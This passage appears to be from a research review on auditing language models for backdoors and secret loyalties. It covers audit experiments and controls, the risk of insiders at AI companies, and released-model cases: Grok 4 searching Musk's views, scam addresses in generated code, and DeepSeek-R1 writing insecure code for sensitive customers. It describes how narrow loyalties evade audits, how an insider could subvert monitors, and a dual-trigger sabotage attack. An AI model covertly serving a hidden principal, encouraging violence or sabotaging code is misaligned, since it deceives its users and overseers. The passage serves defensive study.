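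The module works best on behaviour added after the base model was finished. In two tests where the behaviour was already in the base model, the rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Comparing weights has a similar limitation because it also depends on having a clean original, though the module still provides some signal without one.

### Behaviours behind a rare condition

The flattering and self-promoting models in AuditBench show their behaviour in ordinary answers, and the agent found it reliably by chatting with them. A backdoor with a secret trigger doesn't show up in ordinary answers. If one conversation in a million meets the trigger condition, 2,100 random conversations have about a 0.2% chance of including one that does. Petri's scenarios aren't random, because people write them with particular risks in mind. This improves the odds of meeting a condition that somebody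 has thought of, but not of including an arbitrary trigger phrase.

One AuditBench behaviour is fairly close to a backdoor. The target model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the target write many user messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with milder training against confession. The messages included users introducing themselves as Anthropic staff, and the agent then tested how the target treated such users.

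Microsoft's scanner relies on the same kind of leak. Here too, the models had plenty to reproduce, since half of the conversations used to plant a behaviour were about that behaviour. The condition was also something a user would naturally mention, unlike a meaningless trigger.

Shenoy and colleagues tested their module on nine models that complied with harmful requests only when the requests were encrypted. The module identified the compliance in 58% of trials, and at least once for seven of the nine models, although its training included no encrypted text. None of its reports mentioned the encryption, so an auditor reading them would learn that a model no longer refused harmful requests, but not what kind of prompt would reveal this.

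## Tests for loyalty to an undisclosed principal

One of the AuditBench models covertly favours Russia's interests. This is close to what researchers call a secret loyalty, an undisclosed and deliberately implanted disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. The actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or an executive.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, place such loyalties on two dimensions. The first is how broadly the loyalty activates, which ranges from a narrow signal chosen by the attacker to the model's own running judgement of the situation. The second is how freely the model chooses its actions, from one action fixed in advance to whatever it thinks would help. The extremes look like this:

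| | Fixed action | Freely chosen actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow activation | A password makes the model write one particular security hole | A password makes the model start working for the principal in any way it can |
| Broad activation | The model recommends the principal's product whenever the subject comes up | The model looks for chances to help the principal in everything it does |

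Most of the detectors described so far are for ordinary backdoors, in the top left cell. A loyalty can be easier to find if it activates broadly. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry least about a model that leans towards one government on every political question, because an evaluator can expose it by asking many such questions. They worry most about the bottom right cell, where a model that judges when to act can also judge when acting would be risky. In June 2026 they thought models were not yet capable enough for this, but might be soon.

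### Why trigger search struggles

BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both depend on a stable link between an input and an output. Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, points out that a loyalty may have neither a fixed trigger string nor a fixed output. A loyal model might leave out an awkward fact in one conversation, recommend a supplier in another, and do nothing in the next because somebody might notice if it acted. An auditor reading the outputs would not know whom the model was supposed to help. ToxScreen's models that turned negative about Elon Musk posed a mild form of the same problem.

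Auditors can sometimes recover a condition that depends on the situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested a seven-billion-parameter model that showed a political slant only if the user claimed to work for the US Department of Justice and asked for a policy position. Activation matching recovered both parts of this condition without prior knowledge of either, though the condition was still a specific one that the attacker had chosen.

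### An audit at five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a loyalty by talking to a model. They built test models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters from Qwen 2.5, an open-weight family, and made each loyal to the same politician, whom they call A. If a user held extremist views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The trigger was a kind of situation, although the behaviour was fairly narrow.

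The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extremist intent, and in at most 1% of conversations in which the user wanted to help a different politician. A language model labelled the conversations. The researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand and disagreed with five, all conversations it had wrongly counted as loyal, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

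The auditors used five fixed techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, started its answer for it, started a private scratchpad for it, had it continue raw text, and let it write the user's side of the conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge. For the three main models, the table shows how many answers revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | Single techniques | All five combined |
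| --- | --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition as well | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 0% to 17% | 3% to 6% |
| Both the principal and the condition | 0% to 33% | 5% to 17% |

Auditors who didn't know the principal got nothing from 1,350 answers, even when they knew exactly what triggered the loyalty. Knowing the principal helped more than knowing the trigger.

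An auditor can make up for the low rates in the fourth row by collecting many answers. At 3.3%, 100 independent answers will include at least one that reveals the loyalty about 97% of the time. Recognising a true confession is harder, because a model under pressure to confess often invents a loyalty. Of the 106 answers that a judge model flagged in this study, only 71 held up when the researchers read them, and they could check only because they knew the real loyalty. They also told the judge to count an answer only if it gave the right principal, condition and behaviour. A real auditor might have followed up an answer that named A but got the condition wrong.

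### Automated audits and untampered models

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, the automated auditor, to hold 20 conversations with each model, including the untampered Qwen models, at each level of auditor knowledge. Petri's scores for alarming behaviour did not reliably separate the tampered models from the untampered ones until the auditor knew both the principal and the condition. Even then, they did not consistently separate the seven-billion-parameter models.

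With that knowledge, the researchers found loyal behaviour in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest model, 10 of 20 with the middle one and 8 of 20 with the largest. But the untampered version of the smallest model, which had no loyalty to A, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 because it was willing to go along with many extreme requests. Without this comparison, the 8 conversations from the tampered version would have looked like a successful detection.

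Three more seven-billion-parameter models, trained on datasets in which the relevant examples were rarer, still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations. Even with full knowledge, Petri set it off in only 3 of 60 attempts, so an accurate description of the activation condition was rarely enough to reproduce the behaviour. This is also a problem for the attacker, because a loyalty that rarely appears in unfamiliar conversations will often fail to appear when the attacker wants it. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make the behaviour more general, which might also make it easier for an auditor to set off.

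### Matched controls

A model that encourages A's extremist supporters might also encourage extremist supporters of anyone else. An auditor can check this with a matched control, which repeats the test with another principal in place of A and changes nothing else. The evidence for loyalty to A is the difference between the rates of encouragement in the two tests.

Lamerton and Roger repeated the tests on the seven-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the principal, A. The auditor knew everything else about the loyalty. The fixed questions produced a positive result in 9 of 50 answers for A and in 2 to 4 of 50 for each of the others. A also stood out on three of Petri's four scores. When the auditor knew the principal but not the activation condition, Petri's scores showed no meaningful difference between A and the others.

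The choice of control can change what an auditor concludes. A less selective version of this model also encouraged extremist supporters of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, although some of these were probably labelling errors. Most of the 19 involved politicians similar to A. The rate was 9 of 17 for one of these politicians and 0 of 11 for a more distant one. An auditor who compared A only with the similar politician might have missed the loyalty, and one who used only the distant politician might have mistaken loyalty to a political camp for loyalty to A.

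Clean models also treat some actors better than others, perhaps because one has a worse record or gets more coverage in the training text. An auditor with a clean reference model can subtract this ordinary favouritism:

$$
D = \big[r_s(A) - r_s(B)\big] - \big[r_c(A) - r_c(B)\big]
$$

Here r is the rate at which a model favours the named actor, s is the suspect model and c is the clean one. If the suspect model recommends company A in 60% of purchasing decisions and company B in 40% of identical ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the clean model's rates are 55% and 40%, its gap is 15 points, so D is 5 points. With 100 decisions behind each rate, a difference that small could easily be chance.

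An auditor who has no clean version of a model could compare models from different developers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues this should work because a single principal is unlikely to get into every leading company, so the models could check each other's work. As with activation matching, innocent differences between companies' models would complicate the comparison. It also becomes less useful if one company's models are far ahead of the rest, and the post's author thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

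### The cost of searching for a principal

Matched controls can test a suspicion, but an auditor may not have one. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible principal under each plausible activation condition and comparing the rates. With 200 principals, 50 conditions and 20 runs for each pair, this comes to

$$
200 \times 50 \times 20 = 200{,}000 \text{ audits}
$$

Lamerton and Roger consider even a moderately broad search prohibitively expensive. If a single audit cost $10, this search would cost $2 million. A large developer could afford that for an important model, but most outside auditors could not.

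If the test wrongly flagged 1% of the 10,000 pairs, the search would also produce about 100 false alarms. Repeating the flagged tests with more conversations would eliminate most of them.

A shorter list of principals would reduce the number of audits. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Technical insiders at the companies add another 500 to 2,000 of lower priority. With the same conditions and runs, 25 principals would take 25,000 audits and 2,000 would take two million. Activation conditions are harder to list, and the figure of 50 conditions is arbitrary, since a loyalty could depend on almost any feature of a conversation.

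Identifying the principal first and looking for the condition afterwards would take only 4,000 audits for 200 principals, but it would probably have failed on Lamerton and Roger's model, because A did not stand out in Petri's scores when the auditor did not know the condition. Even then, fixed questions that named A got some revealing answers, so it might be worth trying such questions with many names. But on the three models with rarer loyalty examples, only 2 of 450 answers to those questions were revealing.

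A secret loyalty may also allow a test that has no equivalent for ordinary backdoors. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a loyal model may need to recognise messages from its principal, so an auditor could pose as each candidate principal and see whether the model becomes more obedient. It predicts that a competent attacker will have prepared for the obvious versions of this test. The principal might also use a password to identify themselves, and the auditor would then again have to search for an unknown string.

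### Looking in the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the models' training data. They took 100 random conversations from each of three datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. The instructions didn't mention loyalty.

| Share of the dataset that was poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Number of those that were poisoned |
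| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The percentages fall because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, so they do not show that the monitor got worse. In every sample, it gave the top rating to two harmless conversations and to roughly a third to a half of the poisoned ones. The samples are also tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from about 6% to 79%.

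Suppose a dataset of a million conversations contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and 400 of those get the top rating. If 2% of the harmless conversations also get the top rating, about 20,000 of them will be flagged too. A person reading through the flagged conversations would then find a poisoned one about every 51 conversations, which is tedious but manageable. In an earlier post on the study, *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits*, the researchers argue that a single find should be enough to start a full investigation, because they see no innocent reason for a training conversation in which the assistant gives practical advice on political violence.

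The monitor's task was easier because the poisoned conversations were blatant. But Banerjee and Aarne note that some harmful training data passes content filters even when the defender knows exactly what the attacker is trying to do.

It is also unclear how much poisoned data a loyalty requires. Kwon expects it to require more than a simple backdoor does, which would give a filter more chances to catch the data. A commenter objected that a language model already contains information about the Chinese Communist Party, its goals and how a secret supporter would behave, so a small amount of training might be enough. Kwon agreed, but maintained that it is harder to make the model act on this information in new situations. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, the loyalty needed far more training examples than a fixed-phrase backdoor in a model of the same size. This supports Kwon's view, but it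 is only one comparison on a fairly small model.

### Telling loyalty from knowledge

Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods and encourage others to try white-box ones on their models. But a capable model knows a lot about every prominent politician and government, whether or not it is loyal to any of them, so a probe that responds to A's name may have detected only this knowledge. To show loyalty, the auditor needs evidence that A's interests have a special influence on the model's decisions.

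*LoyalLens*, a small hackathon project by 2vane, attempts to detect loyalty to an undisclosed principal. It compares a model that favours a fictional principal with a control model whose training data differed by only about 120 tokens in the answers. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 1.00, including on prompts that did not mention the principal.

The project then tries to tell whether the model merely likes the principal or treats its interests as a reason to act. Leaving out one additional term, the formula is

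$$
y = \alpha + \beta m
$$

where y is how strongly the model prefers the option that helps the principal, and m is how much is at stake for the principal. Imagine decisions with stakes of 1, 5 and 10. If the model's preference is 2 in all three cases, then α is 2 and β is 0, which means that the model likes the principal but doesn't care how much the principal gains. If the preference rises from 0.2 to 1 to 2, then α is 0 and β is 0.2, and the model is responding to the principal's interests.

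By this measure, the test models favoured the principal but did not treat its interests as a reason to act. The perfect AUROC is therefore evidence that a probe can detect implanted favouritism, but it is only weak evidence about loyalty in the stronger sense. The work is also at a very early stage. It covers models from two families, all with fewer than two billion parameters, and a probe for one principal does not work for another. Most importantly, the method needs an almost identical control model, which an auditor would rarely have. *LoyalLens* contrasts its perfect score with Lamerton and Roger's detection rate of 0%, but much of the difference comes from having that control.

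Kwon proposes looking for signs of deliberation. A model that continually weighs whether to help its principal has to do so even when it decides against acting. This deliberation might show in its written reasoning or in the probabilities it gives to actions it does not take. An auditor could then find the loyalty without first triggering harmful behaviour, which most activation monitors can't do. Kwon calls these methods "somewhat aspirational". They are also less suited to narrow loyalties like the ones Lamerton and Roger built, which may work by simple association without deliberation.

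### Which problem to work on

Kwon and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritise secret loyalties because the threat is serious and can realistically be tackled. As evidence of the threat, they cite test models that pass black-box audits and a released model, Grok 4, that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. They think the problem is tractable because a loyalty has a specific beneficiary for auditors to look for, while a model that becomes misaligned by accident could have almost any goal. They propose building test models that cover both dimensions of loyalty and measuring how well existing defences work on them. The rest of their agenda covers which ways of implanting a loyalty are practical, how to keep monitoring systems trustworthy, and how to find or remove a loyalty after training.

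*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that attackers have something to lose. If investigators trace a loyalty to an employee, the company can dismiss that person and retrain the model with more confidence. Catching a model that became misaligned by accident gives no such confidence, because the next training run may go wrong for the same reason. The author claims only that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, so defending against them may still be very hard.

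Others expect more from protecting the training process. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, audit the finished model, and make sure nobody can swap it for another. Forethought expects that without the record, the other two measures will not be enough in the end. It would still put about 55% of additional research effort into defending models without such a record and 40% into defending those with one, because companies may need the weaker defence before they have built the stronger one.

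The same note, published in January 2026, contains a guess that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. Lamerton and Roger's results from May are evidence against this for narrow loyalties, but they leave open whether a loyalty that affects many more conversations would be easier to catch.

Banerjee and Aarne describe how a company would protect the process. It would restrict who can change the training data, require several people to approve each change, and keep logs that nobody can edit. It would also check that the model in use matches the approved version, and plant known bad examples to test whether its data filters still work. Checking a model during training is harder because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving a full record of every step would take an enormous amount of storage.

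These measures can also help after an attack. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker has to enter the training process somewhere and may leave traces in logs, data or weight changes. Auditors who inspect only the finished model miss this evidence. In the blind audit by Marks and colleagues, the training data helped auditors find the hidden objective.

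A third group thinks much backdoor research studies the wrong triggers. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues object that researchers usually assume a specific phrase triggers a specific behaviour, although models are increasingly able to recognise their situation. Qin and colleagues deliberately left arbitrary strings out of their work.

Fixed strings still matter, however, because two of the three attacks that most concern Forethought use a password, which an insider could add to a company's code or to a model's standing instructions after release. Simple triggers are also useful for ruling out weak detectors, though a detector that catches them may still miss a loyalty. Hughes and colleagues note that a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones.

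### When the attacker is an insider

Securing the training process works only if the people in charge of security are honest. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. Engineers have less authority but work directly with the data and the weights. An insider might therefore control the training data, the logs of changes to it, and the monitors meant to detect suspicious activity. A clean record would then show only that nobody outside the insider's control had tampered with the model.

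Requiring several people to approve a change helps only if they don't all answer to the same executive. A company could also split knowledge of its data filters between teams, so that no single employee knows how to get past all of them, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that this concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system. AI models used as monitors are a further weakness. Kwon notes that if a loyal model has already influenced their training, they may share its loyalty and be unreliable.

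Outside auditors are less exposed to pressure from a company's executives, but they often receive only the finished model. To use evidence from the training process, they would need the company's data and logs, and a way to confirm that nobody had altered them.

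## What has been seen in released models

In the trials, researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they could check an auditor's answer. Outsiders can often establish what a released model does, but usually not why, because they can't see the training data or company decisions behind it. Three cases from 2025 looked enough like implanted behaviour that people asked whether someone had planted it on purpose.

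### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, sometimes searched online for Musk's stance before giving an opinion, which surprised some experts, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). Users noticed this within days. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes opening an account and asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. On the first attempt, it searched X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. Other users saw similar searches on abortion and US immigration, but The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow Musk's views.

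xAI gave its explanation in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, xAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions. It also promised a fix to the underlying model.

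This explanation is plausible, and it fits Willison's question, since he asked for the model's own view. But it comes from the company with the most to lose, and a deliberately implanted preference for Musk could have looked much the same from outside. Kwon and colleagues cite Grok 4 in arguing that secret loyalties should be taken seriously, but nobody has established that the behaviour was deliberate.

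The behaviour was easy to find because users could see the searches. If training had put Musk's opinions into the weights, the model could have given the same answers without searching. An auditor would then have had to compare its answers with Musk's views on many subjects, and with the answers of other models. New instructions could also stop the searches without removing the tendency behind them.

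### Scam addresses in generated code

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token on a trading platform. The script sent the user's private key, which gives full control of a wallet, to a web address run by scammers. Within half an hour they had taken about $2,500. The platform had no official service for this, and the scammers had published documentation for a fake one on several popular developer sites.

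Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned at Scale*, investigated whether this was an isolated case. They started from two public lists of scam sites, on which about 28,600 pages were still readable. Language models turned these pages into roughly 264,000 programming requests that might lead a developer to such a site. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the requested code. Three security services checked the web addresses in the code, and an address counted as malicious if any service flagged it.

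On average, 4.2% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.2% to 5.9%, depending on which model wrote the request and which wrote the code. Every request came from a scam page, and some named the scam's own site, so these rates don't represent everyday programming.

Chen and colleagues therefore also ran a stricter test, discarding any case where the code pointed back to the site behind the request. That left 191 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code. Reviewers judged that a developer might innocently make 177 of these requests, about one in 1,500 of the original set.

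The explanation seems to be contaminated web data. The four models came from three companies, yet 2,029 malicious domains appeared in the output of all four. Chen and colleagues infer that the companies had collected much of the same public internet data. They write that adversaries poisoned the training data "intentionally or not". The scammers certainly meant to steal, but they may have been targeting human readers and affected the language models by accident.

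Contamination of this kind differs from a backdoor, although both can start with text that someone publishes online, as Anthropic points out. Ordinary requests brought out the scam addresses without any trigger, and the addresses were not aimed at one company's model. An auditor who finds the same fault in several unrelated models has good reason to suspect the data they share. The fault could still be a deliberate backdoor, because an attacker who planted a trigger on the open web might reach several companies at once.

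The audit was also much easier than a search for an unknown backdoor, because Chen and colleagues knew what harm to look for and could use existing lists of scam sites to decide where to look. In a later version of the study, they tried 1,377 requests that had misled all four models on seven newer ones, all since superseded. Between 12.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 47.3% (DeepSeek V3.1) of the requests still produced malicious code. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate partly because it blocked 553 of the requests, so the result doesn't show that it had never learned the scam sites' addresses.

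### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

The DeepSeek case looks most like a backdoor, because the quality of the model's code seemed to depend on words that had nothing to do with the task. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on 50 programming tasks. A line in the standing instructions told the model whom it was coding for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of this line and ran every task five times with each. A language model graded the code, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

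19% of R1's answers were insecure when no customer was named. A Western open model's rate was 16% in the same test, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when it was coding for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made its code significantly less secure.

Each version of the line received 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 insecure answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent, an increase that large would occur by chance about once in 70 comparisons, and CrowdStrike had about 120 comparisons to choose from. This calculation is rough because every version used the same tasks, but the Tibet result is weak evidence by itself. The better evidence is that the harmful words clustered around subjects the Chinese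 government censors.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group, and every attempt had severe security holes. In the example it describes, anyone could open the administrator's page. The same kind of request for a football fan club also produced flaws, but much milder ones.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that the cause was training R1 to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". This training may have taught R1 negative associations with certain groups, which may have spilled over into the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases, so training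 one model on another's answers may pass on the tendency.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes R1 described the group as sensitive in its written reasoning, planned the whole program, and then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. The developer quite likely trained these refusals deliberately, since the law gives it an obvious reason to do so. That is not evidence that anyone intended the insecure code.

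### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports failing to reproduce the drop in security, even after making the customer's connection to Falun Gong far more explicit. But in one of these experiments, the grader marked 85% of R1's code as vulnerable when the prompt contained no sensitive words. A rate that high can't rise by almost half, as a rate of 19% can. One reader suspected the grader was faulty, but looked through the answers and concluded that the code really was that insecure.

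gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many experimental details and that the replication team had no background in security. I would not count this as a refutation of CrowdStrike, but it does show how strongly the result depends on the choice of tasks and grader.

*SecDrift* (2026) provides limited evidence on whether any mention of a customer makes code worse. It found that naming a business sector in the prompt had no consistent effect on security. However, it tested sectors, not political subjects, and DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts, so the rates for that model are uncertain.

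Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* extends CrowdStrike's test to newer models. The trials took place in May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. When the prompt mentioned a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, showed increases of 20% or less. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model in the test, showed no increase.

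An increase in flaws tied to a US agency is more worrying than one tied to a censored subject, because an agency is a natural target for espionage. But Booz Allen, itself a contractor to the US government, could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, partly because the models often refused. Those runs covered five models and dozens of conditions, so the smaller increases could easily be noise. The report also states that the models "did not generate backdoors", meaning hidden ways into the software they wrote. The flaws were of ordinary kinds, and the tests can't distinguish honest mistakes from the work of a careful saboteur.

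Booz Allen also tested refusals by pairing requests about China with similar ones about Russia as a control. It reports that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in every case. That is hard to reconcile with its own chart, where no model's average refusal rate on the China-related tasks exceeds 80%.

### Deliberate backdoors and checks before release

None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor. Pogorelec reports that, as of November 2026, Microsoft had not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique its researchers had demonstrated. That finding covers only one technique and only the activity Microsoft could see. A victim who never compared a model's weights with the original might not know about the edit until they noticed a strange command or network connection. Microsoft advises companies to run code from AI agents in isolation, restrict outgoing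 traffic and require human approval for high-impact actions. These precautions limit the damage and could also leave a record for investigators.

A developer can look for hidden behaviour before release, using weights and training data that outsiders can't access. Anthropic's pre-release audit, which Treutlein and colleagues tested in a shortened form, could well have caught Grok 4's habit if one of its scenarios had given the model a search tool and asked for its opinion on a contested subject. It would probably have missed the scam addresses, because they look like any others until someone checks them against a list.

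To catch the DeepSeek effect, a tester would have to think of varying the customer and then grade the code for security. The tester would need about 400 independent answers under each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 27.2% from one of 19%. Booz Allen notes that most companies buying a model run each version of a prompt only once.

### Which behaviours get noticed

Each of the three behaviours was detectable for a different reason. Users could see Grok 4's searches, security companies already had lists of scam sites, and CrowdStrike acknowledges that the political biases it found were fairly easy to anticipate. An attacker who wanted a backdoor to last would avoid behaviour that could be detected in these ways. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in which a model writes vulnerable code only for American projects that also contain a second trigger, such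 as a company name absent from the developer's tests. The victims end up rewriting years' worth of software because they can't tell which code is safe.

Public cases are therefore a poor guide to how common backdoors are. Suppose that each backdoored model has the same independent chance d of being publicly exposed. If there are N such models, the chance that none comes to light is

$$
(1-d)^N
$$

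The table shows how many backdoored models could exist before the chance of seeing no confirmed cases fell below 5%.

| Chance of exposing each model | Backdoored models that could plausibly remain unknown |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | up to 4 |
| 10% | up to 28 |
| 1% | up to 298 |
| 0.1% | up to 2,994 |

Nobody knows d for real backdoors. It is probably high for a crude backdoor in a popular model and close to zero for a well-made backdoor that its owner has never used.

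The public record can also overstate how common backdoors are. People look hardest at models they already distrust, and a test with over a hundred prompt variations will usually turn up something odd. Surprising results also tend to spread more widely than failed replications. Researchers could get a better estimate by scanning a random sample of released models with a detector whose detection and false positive rates are known. They can measure those rates on test models, but they would have to assume that real attackers' backdoors are about as easy to find as those in the test models.
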